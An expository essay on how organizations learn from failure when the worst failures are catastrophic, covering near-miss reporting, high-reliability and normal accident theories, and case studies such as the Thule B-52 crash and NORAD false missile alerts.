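# Limits of trial-and-error organizational learning when the worst failures are catastrophic

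## How organizations learn from failure, and what catastrophe changes

In trial-and-error learning, people in an organization act, observe failures, work out the causes and change their practice. Accident investigations, incident reports and many safety rules are part of this process. It is limited when the worst possible failure is catastrophic, meaning so large or irreversible that those who suffer it cannot use its lesson to try again. Such an organization has to become safe enough before it experiences the failure it would learn most from. Since the 1980s, sociologists, engineers and political scientists have disagreed about whether organizations can do this, mostly with nuclear power, aviation and nuclear weapons in mind. Companies that build advanced AI systems now face the same question.

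### One failure, step by step

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, treat an organization as a collection of routines, meaning its rules, procedures and technologies, together with the beliefs that support them. People use a routine more after it meets a target and less after it misses one. Theorists had mostly left open how a failure leads to a different routine. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, proposed a mechanism for industrial safety, a loop that runs from an incident back to the business that produced it. Simplified, the loop has six steps: act, notice a failure, report it, find its cause, change practice, and remember the change.

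An ordinary pump fault at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska, described in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), shows the loop at work. On 29 July 2022 the plant replaced a booster pump in one of its cooling-water systems. Operators put the pump into service on 27 August, and about six hours later an alarm warned of a hot bearing. Staff found oil leaking and declared the pump inoperable. They traced the overheating to a nut overtightened during the replacement, repaired the bearings, tested the pump and returned it to service on 1 September. Federal inspectors then traced the error to the plant's work instructions for rebuilding these pumps, which left out the manufacturer's directions for installing the bearing.

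That last finding concerns memory. Correcting the instruction protects every pump that later crews rebuild, not just the one with the repaired bearing, even if those crews never heard of the alarm. Levitt and March attribute much of organizational learning to routines, which pass lessons on to people who did not live through the events behind them. But routines decay when experienced staff leave, when newcomers arrive faster than anyone can train them, and when knowledge goes unused for so long that it becomes hard to retrieve.

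Cooke points out that if one step is missing, no learning from that incident takes place. Partial losses also matter because they multiply. If each of the five steps after the initial action preserves 80 per cent of the useful information, only about a third of it reaches future practice. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) draws on interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites to describe a similar chain of seven stages, which managers can use to look for their own weakest stage.

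### What the process needs, and how catastrophe takes it away

Cooper's fault had minor consequences. The pump was out of service for five days, and the inspectors rated the lapse as having very low safety significance. Trial and error needs failures of this kind, which leave people and equipment in place for another attempt. An explosion at the Westray mine in Nova Scotia on 9 May 1992 killed 26 miners. Other mines could still study what had happened, so the industry could learn from an event that was catastrophic for one workforce. Whether a failure is survivable therefore depends on who is meant to learn from it. The further the damage spreads, the fewer organizations remain outside it to learn, and a failure that reached everyone would leave no one to learn.

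Failures also have to be frequent enough to reveal a pattern. Levitt and March's clearest example of learning by doing is aircraft manufacture, where the labour cost of the nth airframe roughly follows Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the cost of the first airframe and a is a constant that differs between industries. If a is 0.32, every doubling of output cuts the cost by about a fifth. A busy factory can double its output many times, but a reactor operator who learned only from core meltdowns would wait decades for a second data point. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) describes commercial aviation as a victim of its own success because an industry that learns by studying accidents has less to study as accidents become rarer.

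The scarcity of severe incidents distorts estimates of loss as well as slowing them down. Cooke writes the expected loss over a period as the expected number of incidents multiplied by their expected severity, and concludes that an organization should aim to reduce severity, whatever happens to the count. But expected severity is hard to estimate. If 9,999 incidents in 10,000 each cause a loss of one unit and the other causes a loss of a million, the average loss is about 101 units. A record of 1,000 incidents has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of the large losses, in which case its average would be one unit.

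People tend to learn badly from rare failures. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* describes learners who see mainly the peculiarities of the case and fall back on wishful thinking or on what they already believed. Levitt and March add that disputes over responsibility and legal liability make it even harder to draw sound inferences. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organizations manage to interpret infrequent events when "history is not generous with experience".

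The quiet years between such events are also harmful. Cooke built a simulation in which lessons fade unless new incidents renew them, and fewer remembered lessons lead to fewer corrective actions and more severe incidents. Over 50 simulated weeks without incidents, the stock of lessons shrank and the potential severity of the next incident rose. Incidents then resumed at one a week, which restored the lessons and reduced the severity. These results follow from the equations Cooke chose, so they illustrate forgetting but do not measure it. They also depend on the simulated organization surviving week 50, when an incident would be most severe.

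To learn from a failure, people must be able to see that something has failed. At Cooper the nut had been too tight for 29 days before an alarm revealed it, while the damage was still slight. The British sociologist Barry Turner argued in the 1970s that disasters usually lack such a signal. As *It's time to step it up* summarizes his theory, they develop over a long incubation period in which people believe the organization is operating safely and miss or ignore the early signs. Trial and error can do harm during this period. Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when an organization succeeds whatever it does and therefore grows attached to whichever routines it happened to start with. Similarly, a dangerous practice that has not yet caused an accident counts as a success, so people repeat it with growing confidence.

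Finally, an organization can learn from past failures only if they resemble future ones. The lesson of the overtightened nut transfers easily because the next pump of that type will have the same nut in the same place. But a catastrophe may require several faults to coincide, and records of single faults contain no example of the combination. The resemblance weakens further when the technology changes between failures. Levitt and March include both rapid change and individually very unlikely dangers among the circumstances in which organizations have too little experience to learn from.

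### Near misses, precursors and other people's accidents

Organizations whose worst failures would be catastrophic try to learn from lesser events, such as near misses and precursors. A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, at least partly by luck. A precursor is an event on a known or suspected path to a larger accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) warns against using the terms interchangeably. It describes a near miss as an almost complete chain of events that needed only one more to become an accident. A precursor may be any event in the chain, including one far from the end. On these definitions, a near miss is an especially severe precursor, and most precursors are not near misses.

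After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to search operating reports for precursors. The commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) classifies failed or degraded equipment as a precursor if it raised the probability of damage to the reactor core by at least one in a million. For an event such as a sudden shutdown, analysts calculate the probability that core damage would follow and compare it with one in a million or with a higher threshold specific to the plant.

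The Cooper pump fell below the threshold, as did a transformer fire that shut down the reactor at Waterford, Louisiana, in March 2024 and took 41 minutes to put out. Analysts estimated the chance of core damage given that event at six in a million, below Waterford's threshold of eighteen in a million. They counted 74 precursors across the American industry between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. All these figures come from models of how a plant can fail. A precursor on a path that nobody has modelled may not receive a risk estimate, which is why the definition has to refer to known or suspected paths.

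Vicarious learning means learning from the failures of other organizations. Lessons spread through regulators, trade associations, consultants, staff who change employers, schools and the technical press. Levitt and March argue that firms have reason to guard knowledge that gives them an advantage, and that some of what an organization hears from others may be its own earlier account repeated back, which makes the pool of experience look larger than it is. Even sharing within one company can fail. In June 1997 the drive shaft blew out of a valve at a Shell chemical plant in Deer Park, Texas, and the escaping gas exploded. Valves of the same type had already failed in a similar way there and at other Shell sites, and federal investigators concluded that the company had not adequately identified, shared or acted on the lessons.

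### Two theories of accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, concluded from Three Mile Island that certain systems will sometimes have serious accidents whatever their operators do. In his normal accident theory, published in 1984, these systems are both interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in unplanned and unexpected sequences, and tightly coupled, meaning those effects spread fast and leave little room to intervene. Four separate failures interacted at Three Mile Island, and the essay *High reliability organizations* quotes Perrow's verdict that "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

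High-reliability theory grew out of studies of organizations that seemed to contradict this prediction, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick held that some organizations run hazardous technology with very few serious failures because of how they are organized and what they focus on. Their leaders put safety first, they duplicate critical people and equipment, and they let those closest to a problem act on it. They also learn by trial and error, aided by simulation and other substitutes for failure.

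In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons. Purcell's review of the book notes that its opening chapter presents the theories as opposing accounts of accidents and of organizational learning. Nuclear weapons were a hard case for pessimists because their safety record looked so good, but Sagan found a history of close calls. He largely sided with Perrow and added reasons why organizations fail to learn, including ambiguous causes and secrecy. The debate since then has focused on four points.

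Researchers disagree about what the lack of a nuclear weapons catastrophe proves. Sagan regarded it as a source of false confidence. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, by contrast, cites the very low accident rates of some complex, tightly coupled systems, including nuclear weapons, as a reason to doubt that Perrow's two categories are detailed enough.

The theories disagree about near misses in much the same way. On Perrow's account, a small error can cascade into a disaster, so a near miss shows that the dangerous combination exists.

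High-reliability researchers see a chance for what *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* calls "vigilant management and timely intervention" before the next error grows into an accident. Investigators can't tell from a record of close calls alone whether luck or sound defences prevented the accidents, so they have to find out what stopped each one.

An organization can't learn from a failure if the people who see it keep quiet. High-reliability theorists expect a strong safety culture to get people to report bad news, and Cooke recommends that managers reward those who do. Sagan expected blame, politics and rivalry between organizations to keep much of the bad news hidden, and Perrow called a safety culture a sincere goal but a fantasy.

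The remaining dispute is whether lessons from one system carry over to the next. If reliability comes from habits such as attention to small anomalies and deference to expertise, an organization can keep those habits when the technology changes. If accidents come from interactions specific to each design, a repair removes one path to an accident but leaves the others, and an added safety device can create new ones. The next system would then bring combinations of faults that no one had yet had the chance to learn from.

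## The high-reliability case: learning without suffering the catastrophe

High-reliability theory starts from the problem that a catastrophe allows no second attempt. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, argued that organizations running very hazardous technology cannot make trial and error their preferred way of learning in their central operations. Their colleague Gene Rochlin defined such organizations partly by their reluctance to learn their primary tasks by trial and error "for fear that the first error will be the last trial" (quoted in Roberts, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*). The reluctance applies only to primary tasks. An air traffic control centre can try a new shift roster and drop it if it works badly, but it can't find the safe distance between aircraft by shrinking the gap until two collide.

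*The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (Bourrier, 2011) reports that the Berkeley researchers rejected the idea that trial and error is the best way to manage potential risks, and were reluctant to follow Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who defended it. Critics often mistake high reliability theory for simple faith in trial and error, partly because Sagan grouped the Berkeley researchers with Wildavsky.

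According to Bourrier, the group was interested in organizations for which one error could end the whole industry, so the "last trial" need not involve physical destruction. Rochlin's criteria therefore include outside pressure. Society lets the organization continue only if it stays highly reliable, also expects it to keep delivering its service, and notices almost at once when reliability or service slips. Few organizations meet these conditions, and the researchers never counted NASA among them. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian power company.

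Even these organizations don't treat every failure as intolerable. Paul Schulman and Emery Roe, whose work Roberts summarizes, distinguish events that must never happen, such as a release of radioactivity, from events that will sometimes happen, such as a power cut. An electricity company can get better at restoring power by restoring it often, but it needs another way to learn about the events it must never allow.

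Karl Weick wrote in his 1987 article *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* that the further an error could spread, the less willing people are to learn about it by making it. They may therefore know least about the errors that could do the most damage. High-reliability theorists propose several substitutes for that missing experience.

### Small errors and near misses

The most direct substitute is to study small failures as closely as other organizations study large ones. Weick and Sutcliffe argue in *Managing the Unexpected* that fighting fires is among the best investments an organization can make, because neglected small problems can grow into a crisis. They are answering managers who complain that fighting fires all day keeps them from more important work.

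This advice fits Turner's account of disasters that incubate unseen, because each small error gives people a chance to find one hidden fault before it combines with others. In a chapter that Roberts introduces, Peter Madsen builds on Turner and argues that organizations need to learn from their own experience, other organizations' experience, near misses and simulations. Together, these sources help people correct hidden faults early, limit the damage once an accident begins, and revise their beliefs afterwards.

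The method assumes that small and large failures share causes. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, traces a strong version of this assumption to the engineering culture of the nuclear and chemical industries, where engineers have long believed that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. If so, an organization can learn as much from a near miss as from the accident itself, with almost none of the harm. But if the worst accidents develop along different paths from everyday mishaps, an organization could eliminate the mishaps and remain just as exposed to catastrophe.

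American aviation has an elaborate system for learning from such events. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of anything they consider a safety problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds and NASA oversees. Retired pilots and controllers read the reports and sort them by what could have happened, whatever the actual outcome. They pass on reports of urgent hazards at once, and sometimes call the person who wrote a report for more detail.

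After an accident, the analysts also search the collected reports for earlier near accidents in similar conditions, which helps them tell a real precursor from a coincidence. After a striking near accident, they search for others like it, form a hypothesis about the common cause and tell the FAA.

One such search found that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. These near misses showed that the distance was unsafe before anyone died from following the rule. But the finding did not reach the right people at the FAA, which took no corrective action until after several accidents. The reporting system can recommend changes but has no authority to make them. Tamuz concludes that near-miss analysis can identify a danger in advance, but that its findings must reliably reach the people who decide.

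### Rewards for reporting one's own mistakes

The only witness to a near miss is often the person who made the mistake. Tamuz points out that organizations tend to use the same information to discipline people and to look for precursors to accidents, which gives everyone involved a reason to keep quiet.

The aviation system reduces that risk for pilots. Reporting is voluntary, and staff remove the names of people and airlines so that nobody can use a report for discipline or in court. A pilot who reports a possible violation also gains limited immunity. The FAA may still penalize the violation, but it will not suspend the pilot's certificate. This immunity does not cover accidents or deliberate violations, so nobody can commit sabotage and then avoid suspension by reporting it.

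Pilots respond to this offer in different ways. Some send a few lines, apparently just to obtain the protection. Others explain at length how their own violation could have led to an accident. Still others describe dangers that involved no violation, although they gain nothing by doing so. This last group suggests that immunity is only part of why pilots report. Flying instructors teach student pilots to use the forms, and the pilots' association urges its members to file reports, so reporting has also become a professional duty.

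Weick recommends that organizations praise reliability itself. Managers easily overlook it, because a day on which many small corrections prevented an accident looks the same as a day on which nothing went wrong. If managers reward only output, people learn to spend less time on corrections. Madsen and Vinit Desai similarly argue, in another of the chapters that Roberts introduces, that organizations have to balance their incentives to reward both efficiency and safety.

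Voluntary reports can show analysts what goes wrong, but not how often. The number of reports rises and falls with people's willingness to write them, so Tamuz warns against reading a change in the count as a change in safety. For example, a safety campaign that doubled the number of reports might make a safe year look dangerous.

### Simulation, drills and stories

Simulators and drills let people learn by trial and error where a real error could be catastrophic. A crew can let a simulated reactor overheat, see the consequences, discuss what they missed and start again. Over a year they might go through more emergencies than a real plant would produce in several careers. Roberts lists continuous training among the practices that the early research found in all three organizations it studied. Besides rehearsing known procedures, the training taught people to recognize hazards and respond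 to problems nobody had planned for, and it built trust between colleagues. Seth Kaplan and Mary Waller add that simulation lets a team experience how its members' actions affect one another as a crisis develops, which no one can learn alone from a manual.

A simulator, though, contains only the faults its designers thought of and behaves only as they believe the real system would. A crew may become very good at handling the accidents that experts already understand. This is one reason training for surprises matters so much to the high-reliability case, and also why it is the hardest part of that case to verify.

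Weick argued that accidents become likely when a system can produce more kinds of trouble than the people running it can recognize. He concluded that organizations should make their people, collectively, as complex as the technology. Better communication helps because different people notice different signs of trouble, and delegation lets those who notice a sign act on it.

Stories make people more complex in this sense without exposing them to danger. Weick counted stories among the substitutes for trial and error, along with imagination, simulation and other people's experience. Someone who has heard how a colleague got into trouble and out of it knows one more way the system can fail. They are also more likely to stay calm when it happens, because they know someone else has coped with it before.

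The aviation reporting system's newsletter uses stories to connect rules to things a pilot might actually see. One issue quoted a pilot who was accelerating down a runway when "a shadow appeared". It was the shadow of another aircraft landing immediately in front. The editors chose the story because people overlooked this danger even though every pilot already knew the rule about checking for other traffic.

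Stories can also preserve the reason for a rule. Roberts tells an apocryphal one about an American artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with an arm stretched out and a fist clenched, and nobody could explain why. A veteran of the previous war recognized the gesture as holding the horses. The drill had continued for years after the horses were gone. An organization that remembers its procedures but not the reasons for them can't tell which ones still prevent accidents, so it may drop one that does.

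### Other organizations' failures

Vicarious learning gives organizations more events to learn from. A fault that occurs once in ten years at each of 50 airlines will look like an isolated oddity to each airline, but a national office that reads all their reports will see about five cases a year. Tamuz identifies this as the main strength of the aviation system.

Removing the airlines' names from pooled data encourages competitors to contribute but also hides any fault specific to one company. American Airlines set up a separate programme with its pilots' union and the FAA, in which analysts knew the local circumstances and members had the authority to make changes. They revised confusing procedures and arranged extra training for individual pilots. British Airways began with a similar internal system and later expanded it as other airlines adopted the same model, so that the airlines could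 share data and still correct their own faults.

The methods have also spread to other industries. Hospital transfusion departments and the American veterans' hospitals set up systems for reporting close calls after studying aviation. Researchers can use industry accident records to test how much such borrowing helps.

### Samples of one or fewer

Each of these substitutes requires people to draw conclusions from very few events, or from events that never quite happened. March, Sproull and Tamuz worked out the logic of doing so in the 1991 paper introduced earlier. They say that an organization with too little history can either experience its few events more richly or simulate events it has not had.

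People can experience an event more richly by collecting more detail about it. A single accident contains hundreds of decisions, warnings and responses, and people can learn from each one. Engineers, operators and managers will also interpret the accident differently, and an organization that keeps several explanations in consideration has more to learn from than one that quickly settles on a single cause. Events can also change what people want. After a frightening failure, managers may realize how much they value a safety margin they had been prepared to cut.

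Organizations concentrate on critical incidents. According to March and colleagues, an event becomes critical because it changed the course of history, changed what people believed, or has power as a metaphor. None of these makes an event typical, so a dramatic accident may attract years of study while a more common path to disaster gets little attention.

The other method treats what happened as one draw from a range of possible outcomes. Suppose an airport averages 20 near collisions on its runways each year, and one such event in 5,000 would end in a crash. Crashes would then occur about once in 250 years on average. Ten years of accident records would probably contain no crashes (the chance is about 96 per cent), and managers would learn almost nothing from them. The same ten years would contain about 200 near collisions. If the annual number doubled to 40, managers could notice within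 a year or two, provided the count came from something more dependable than voluntary reports.

The weak point of this calculation is the figure of one in 5,000. Nobody at the airport has observed it, so it has to come from a model, experience elsewhere or expert judgement, and any error in it produces a proportional error in the estimate of risk. If the true figure were one in 500, the airport should expect a crash every 25 years, even with the same record of near collisions.

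March, Sproull and Tamuz observed that people can also read a near collision in opposite ways, as evidence of danger because the aircraft came so close, or as evidence of safety because the pilot avoided the collision. Hypothetical histories leave even more room for interpretation, since people have to imagine the outcome as well as its causes.

March and colleagues distinguish between the reliability and the validity of organizational learning. Learning is reliable when members of the organization share a stable interpretation of events, and valid when their interpretation helps them understand, predict and control what happens. It can be reliable without being valid if everyone agrees on a false explanation. March and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they describe are "not guaranteed" to produce agreement, valid knowledge, better performance or even survival.

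This warning matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary failures. A factory that misdiagnoses a recurring defect learns of its mistake when the defect returns. But a false explanation of how a catastrophe would happen can go unchallenged for decades, and the event that finally disproves it may be the catastrophe itself. High-reliability theorists answer with habits that sustain disagreement, such as reluctance to simplify and deference to expertise over rank. These habits make it more likely that someone will question a comfortable explanation, but they can't test whether it is true.

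### Wildavsky's case for many small trials

Wildavsky thought that the search for substitutes could go too far. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted trial and error with trial without error, the rule that nobody may try something new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. No one can give such a guarantee, he argued, because people discover many harms only by trying things. A society that insisted on one would lose the benefits of new technology, including improvements in safety.

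Wildavsky preferred many small trials by many independent people, because their errors would be small, would come to light early, and would each yield knowledge that helped with the next. He called the capacity to cope with unexpected trouble resilience, and contrasted it with anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent dangers. Most predicted dangers never arrive, and an organization that spends heavily on preventing all of them has less left to deal with one it failed to predict.

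Wildavsky supported anticipation where people can confidently predict a danger and know how to prevent it, so nobody needs to suffer a well-understood irreversible harm in order to learn from it. He objected to treating merely suspected harms the same way, since almost any new activity might lead to something irreversible. But some irreversible harms are also hard to predict. His argument works best when errors stay small, and with an unfamiliar technology, no one may know in advance whether they will.

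The Berkeley group did not follow Wildavsky, because the organizations it studied could not rely on errors staying small. It was also looking at single organizations, while Wildavsky had a whole society in mind, where one company's failed experiment is a small error from which the others learn. Many independent trials protect a society only while the damage from each stays with those who made it. A country's air traffic control system has no rivals running parallel experiments, and its failure would not be small for anyone.

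The two positions are closer on small failures. A simulator session is a small trial with a small error, and so, in effect, is a near miss that someone reports and studies. Both sides want organizations to learn from such events, but they disagree about whether people should seek them out in live operations, where a trial that looks small may turn out not to be.

Wildavsky's argument also bears on how these organizations became reliable, which the Berkeley research left open. The researchers chose organizations because they already performed unusually well, and did not compare them with a sample of worse performers. Roberts acknowledges that the researchers knew little about the organizations' pasts, and that all of the organizations had taken many years to reach the standard the researchers saw. American air traffic control grew out of concern about the safety of flying in the 1930s, when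 controllers followed aircraft with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights and had no direct radio link to the pilots. The Berkeley studies describe how mature organizations control a hazardous technology, but they provide much less evidence that an organization could reach that point with a new technology without serious accidents on the way.

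## The structural case: organizations misread, distort and hide their failures

American nuclear forces had many of the features that high-reliability theorists recommend, including backup systems, strict discipline and a practice of studying their mistakes. None of their weapons had ever detonated by accident. Sagan still concluded in *The Limits of Safety* that these features had not made the arsenal safe. In a passage that *High reliability organizations* reproduces, he called it a plausible belief that well-designed organizations can make up for known human frailties. He objected that organizations have frailties of their own, which affect how they learn.

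### Four obstacles to learning

Feedback from a near accident is usually ambiguous because several things went wrong before something stopped them, and investigators can rarely rerun the event to see which of them mattered. Sagan argued that people tend to misread this feedback as reassuring. Those who run a hazardous system usually believe it is safe, so they may record a close call as proof that the safeguards work.

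Investigations are also political, because identifying a cause means assigning blame. Few powerful people are at risk when investigators blame a careless operator or a broken part, but a design flaw implicates everyone who approved the design. If the investigators stop at the operator, the organization retrains or dismisses someone and keeps the design.

People who expect blame also soften their reports or write none, so their superiors see a cleaner record than the true one and have less reason to look for trouble. Sagan thought that strict military discipline could make this worse by encouraging units to protect their own. American aviation tries to counter the fear of blame by offering its pilots immunity. Industrial organizations have this problem too. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of European guidelines for industry, lists under-reporting,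 analyses that stop at direct causes and hostility to bad news among the symptoms of failure to learn.

Secrecy keeps lessons from spreading even after people have written them down. Nuclear commands gave information only to those with a need to know, so a crew at one base might never hear of an accident at another. Rival services and agencies had reasons to hide embarrassing facts from each other. Classification also kept information from the outsiders most likely to question an official explanation.

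None of this requires incompetence. Sagan blamed the problems he found on the inherent limits of organizations, and his book concludes that the military "performed with more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

Todd La Porte answered for the Berkeley group in a 1994 article, *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He objected that the group had only tried to describe how a few unusually reliable organizations worked, and had never offered its list of features as a recipe for preventing accidents. Bourrier notes that Perrow, too, meant normal accident theory to cover very few accidents.

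If the reply is right, a badly run nuclear command doesn't refute the Berkeley research, but the research is also less useful to others. If the features only describe organizations that were already reliable, another organization can't assume that adopting them will make it reliable too. *Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability*, Sagan's contribution to the same exchange, kept the emphasis on interests and power, which the Berkeley studies had largely left aside.

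### The bomber crash at Thule

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule, Greenland. PS Audio's *Command and Control*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons accidents, attributes the fire to rubber cushions that had blocked a heating vent, where hot air from the engines set them alight. The crew could not put out the fire and bailed out after the aircraft lost power. The bomber hit the ice seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

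The Air Force had already had one such accident. In January 1966 a B-52 on a similar patrol collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, and two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs broke open and contaminated farmland. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to end the patrols, but military leaders kept a smaller number going until the second crash. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States ended its airborne alert the day after that crash, though it kept armed bombers on runways, ready to take off, until 1991.

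Sagan devoted a chapter to a danger that the planners of these flights had overlooked. The bomber was at Thule to watch over a radar station that would give early warning of a missile attack. If commanders in the United States lost contact with the station, the crew overhead could tell them whether missiles had destroyed it or a cable had failed.

But if the bomber had crashed into the station, both sources would have stopped reporting at once, perhaps with an explosion on the site, and commanders might well have concluded that an attack had begun. Planners had treated the aircraft and the radar as independent, although one could destroy the other. Sagan also found that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had not told its civilian superiors that it kept an aircraft over Thule, so they had no chance to notice the flaw.

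Ending the patrols removed this danger along with the risk of contamination, without anyone having to understand the danger. The more general lesson, that a backup can itself cause a false alarm, applied to other parts of the warning system.

Critics of Perrow and Sagan point out that the bombs at Thule did not produce a nuclear explosion. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues observed in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that Perrow had classed nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet none had detonated accidentally in more than 60 years. They found that Sagan's near misses raise the familiar dispute over whether luck or sound defences prevented disaster.

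An earlier crash fits both readings. In 1961 a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the forces of the break-up pulled the lanyard that a crew member would normally pull to release the bombs. As History News Network recounts, one bomb then went through every arming step but one, and only a single switch prevented a thermonuclear explosion. That safeguard worked, but one event had carried the bomb through all the other steps, so the safeguards gave less protection than their number suggested. A record without accidental detonations also does not rule out the danger that concerned Sagan at Thule, that an accident might lead someone to start a war.

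### False warnings of a Soviet attack

On 9 November 1979, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, reported a massive Soviet missile launch. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) recounts the false alarm from declassified documents. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. In one account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute from calling President Carter when an aide phoned to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

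Software for testing the computers had somehow sent a simulated attack to the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. But press reports based on Pentagon briefings said a staff member had loaded the wrong tape. The New York Times's sources said the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. *False Alarm*, the official report to Carter, stated that the system "properly and automatically" transmits such warnings, and attributed the public concern to people unfamiliar with its safeguards.

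Test data had already caused a false warning in 1962, yet in 1979 simulated attacks could still appear on the same screens as real ones. Sagan found that in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba. Its operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for a real attack.

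Another fault produced three false alerts the next spring. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, traced all three to one component. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. Staff recognized it as an anomaly and took no action. In the early hours of 3 June, displays at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

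Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, told the Senate what had gone wrong. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty chip had randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending. As at Thule, the danger came from something planners had added to make the warning system more dependable.

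After the 3 June alert, engineers installed a program to recognize a repeat. NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. When the error returned on 6 June, the new program did not immediately identify it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Officials' handling of these events shows all four obstacles. The feedback stayed ambiguous even after engineers had identified the 46-cent chip, because they could not make it fail again in tests. Four laboratories and contractors examined the tarnish on its pins, and each concluded that the tarnish had not caused the failure. Reporting was also poor. NORAD's spokesmen thought equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but the command had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980. Officials kept the alert of 28 May so quiet that the public did not learn of it until the National Security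 Archive published its documents in 2012.

Politics influenced how officials explained the false warnings. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Sagan's argument, defence officials blamed a cheap chip or a mistaken individual for warnings that were symptoms of problems in the design of the command system. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had been reporting problems in the system's management since 1978.

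GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) described a computer programme divided among eight contractors and four Air Force offices, only one of them at NORAD. NORAD's commander had asked three times, without success, for the programme's manager to move nearby. The auditors called the false alerts preventable and attributed them to procedural errors and faulty software design.

Hart and Goldwater, however, thought "the total system worked properly", because people noticed that the sensors showed no missiles and stopped the response. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, likewise told Carter to expect more false alerts and to rely on human safeguards. Sagan replied that these safeguards had operated in favourable conditions. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, the same officers might have launched the bombers or done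 something worse.

Even so, NORAD learned a good deal. It built a separate site for testing software, changed the format of its routine messages, and gave its staff a display of what they were transmitting. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check a NORAD warning against the sensors before alerting crews. Fighters had taken off during the false alarm of November 1979, but they stayed on the ground in June 1980.

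In 1985 GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false events were still occurring. But according to Bruce Blair, an authority on nuclear command, the failures after 1980 did not trigger alert measures. On this evidence, the organization became better at containing false warnings than at preventing them. Containment is valuable, but it depends on people having enough time to recognize each new error.

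### Why fixing the last accident may not prevent the next

Perrow's theory implies that an organization that reported every failure honestly would still be at risk of accidents, because repairing one path to an accident leaves the others open. *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2008) quotes Perrow's conclusion that normal accidents "cannot be prevented."

A complex system can have far more possible interactions than an organization will ever experience. A system with 100 components has 161,700 combinations of three. Making one component incapable of failing would remove the 4,851 combinations that include it, while adding a safety device instead would create 4,950 new ones. Most combinations are harmless, and the count doesn't measure how likely any of them is. But nobody could test them all, and an organization that waited for accidents to reveal the dangerous ones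 would discover very few.

Added safety devices have caused accidents in this way. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes one at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's criticism of backups but not his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. Engineers can also remove a hazard, use a less dangerous material or separate parts that affect one another, and these changes often make a system simpler. Engineers don't have to foresee every accident to protect people, since lifeboats, for example, can save passengers whatever causes a ship to sink.

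NORAD's new message format was a repair of this kind. Routine messages no longer had space for a missile count, so a faulty chip could not turn a routine message into an attack report just by changing a digit. The repair dealt with faults nobody had yet seen, as well as the one that had occurred.

Separating the parts of a system usually has drawbacks, however. The Strategic Air Command's old rule of alerting crews at any sign of attack let a small error spread quickly, but it also gave the bombers more time to escape a real attack. Missiles launched from submarines might leave them only a few minutes. Sagan, too, came to recommend loosening such links. In *On the Brink*, a review of Schlosser's history, he argued that no American nuclear policy required keeping more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch.

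Leveson and colleagues also doubt that Perrow's categories can show which systems are bound to have accidents. Perrow assigned each industry to a single category, although engineers can build tightly or loosely coupled versions of the same technology. He acknowledged in a footnote that his reasoning might be circular, since he may have judged how tightly coupled each kind of system was partly from how often it had accidents.

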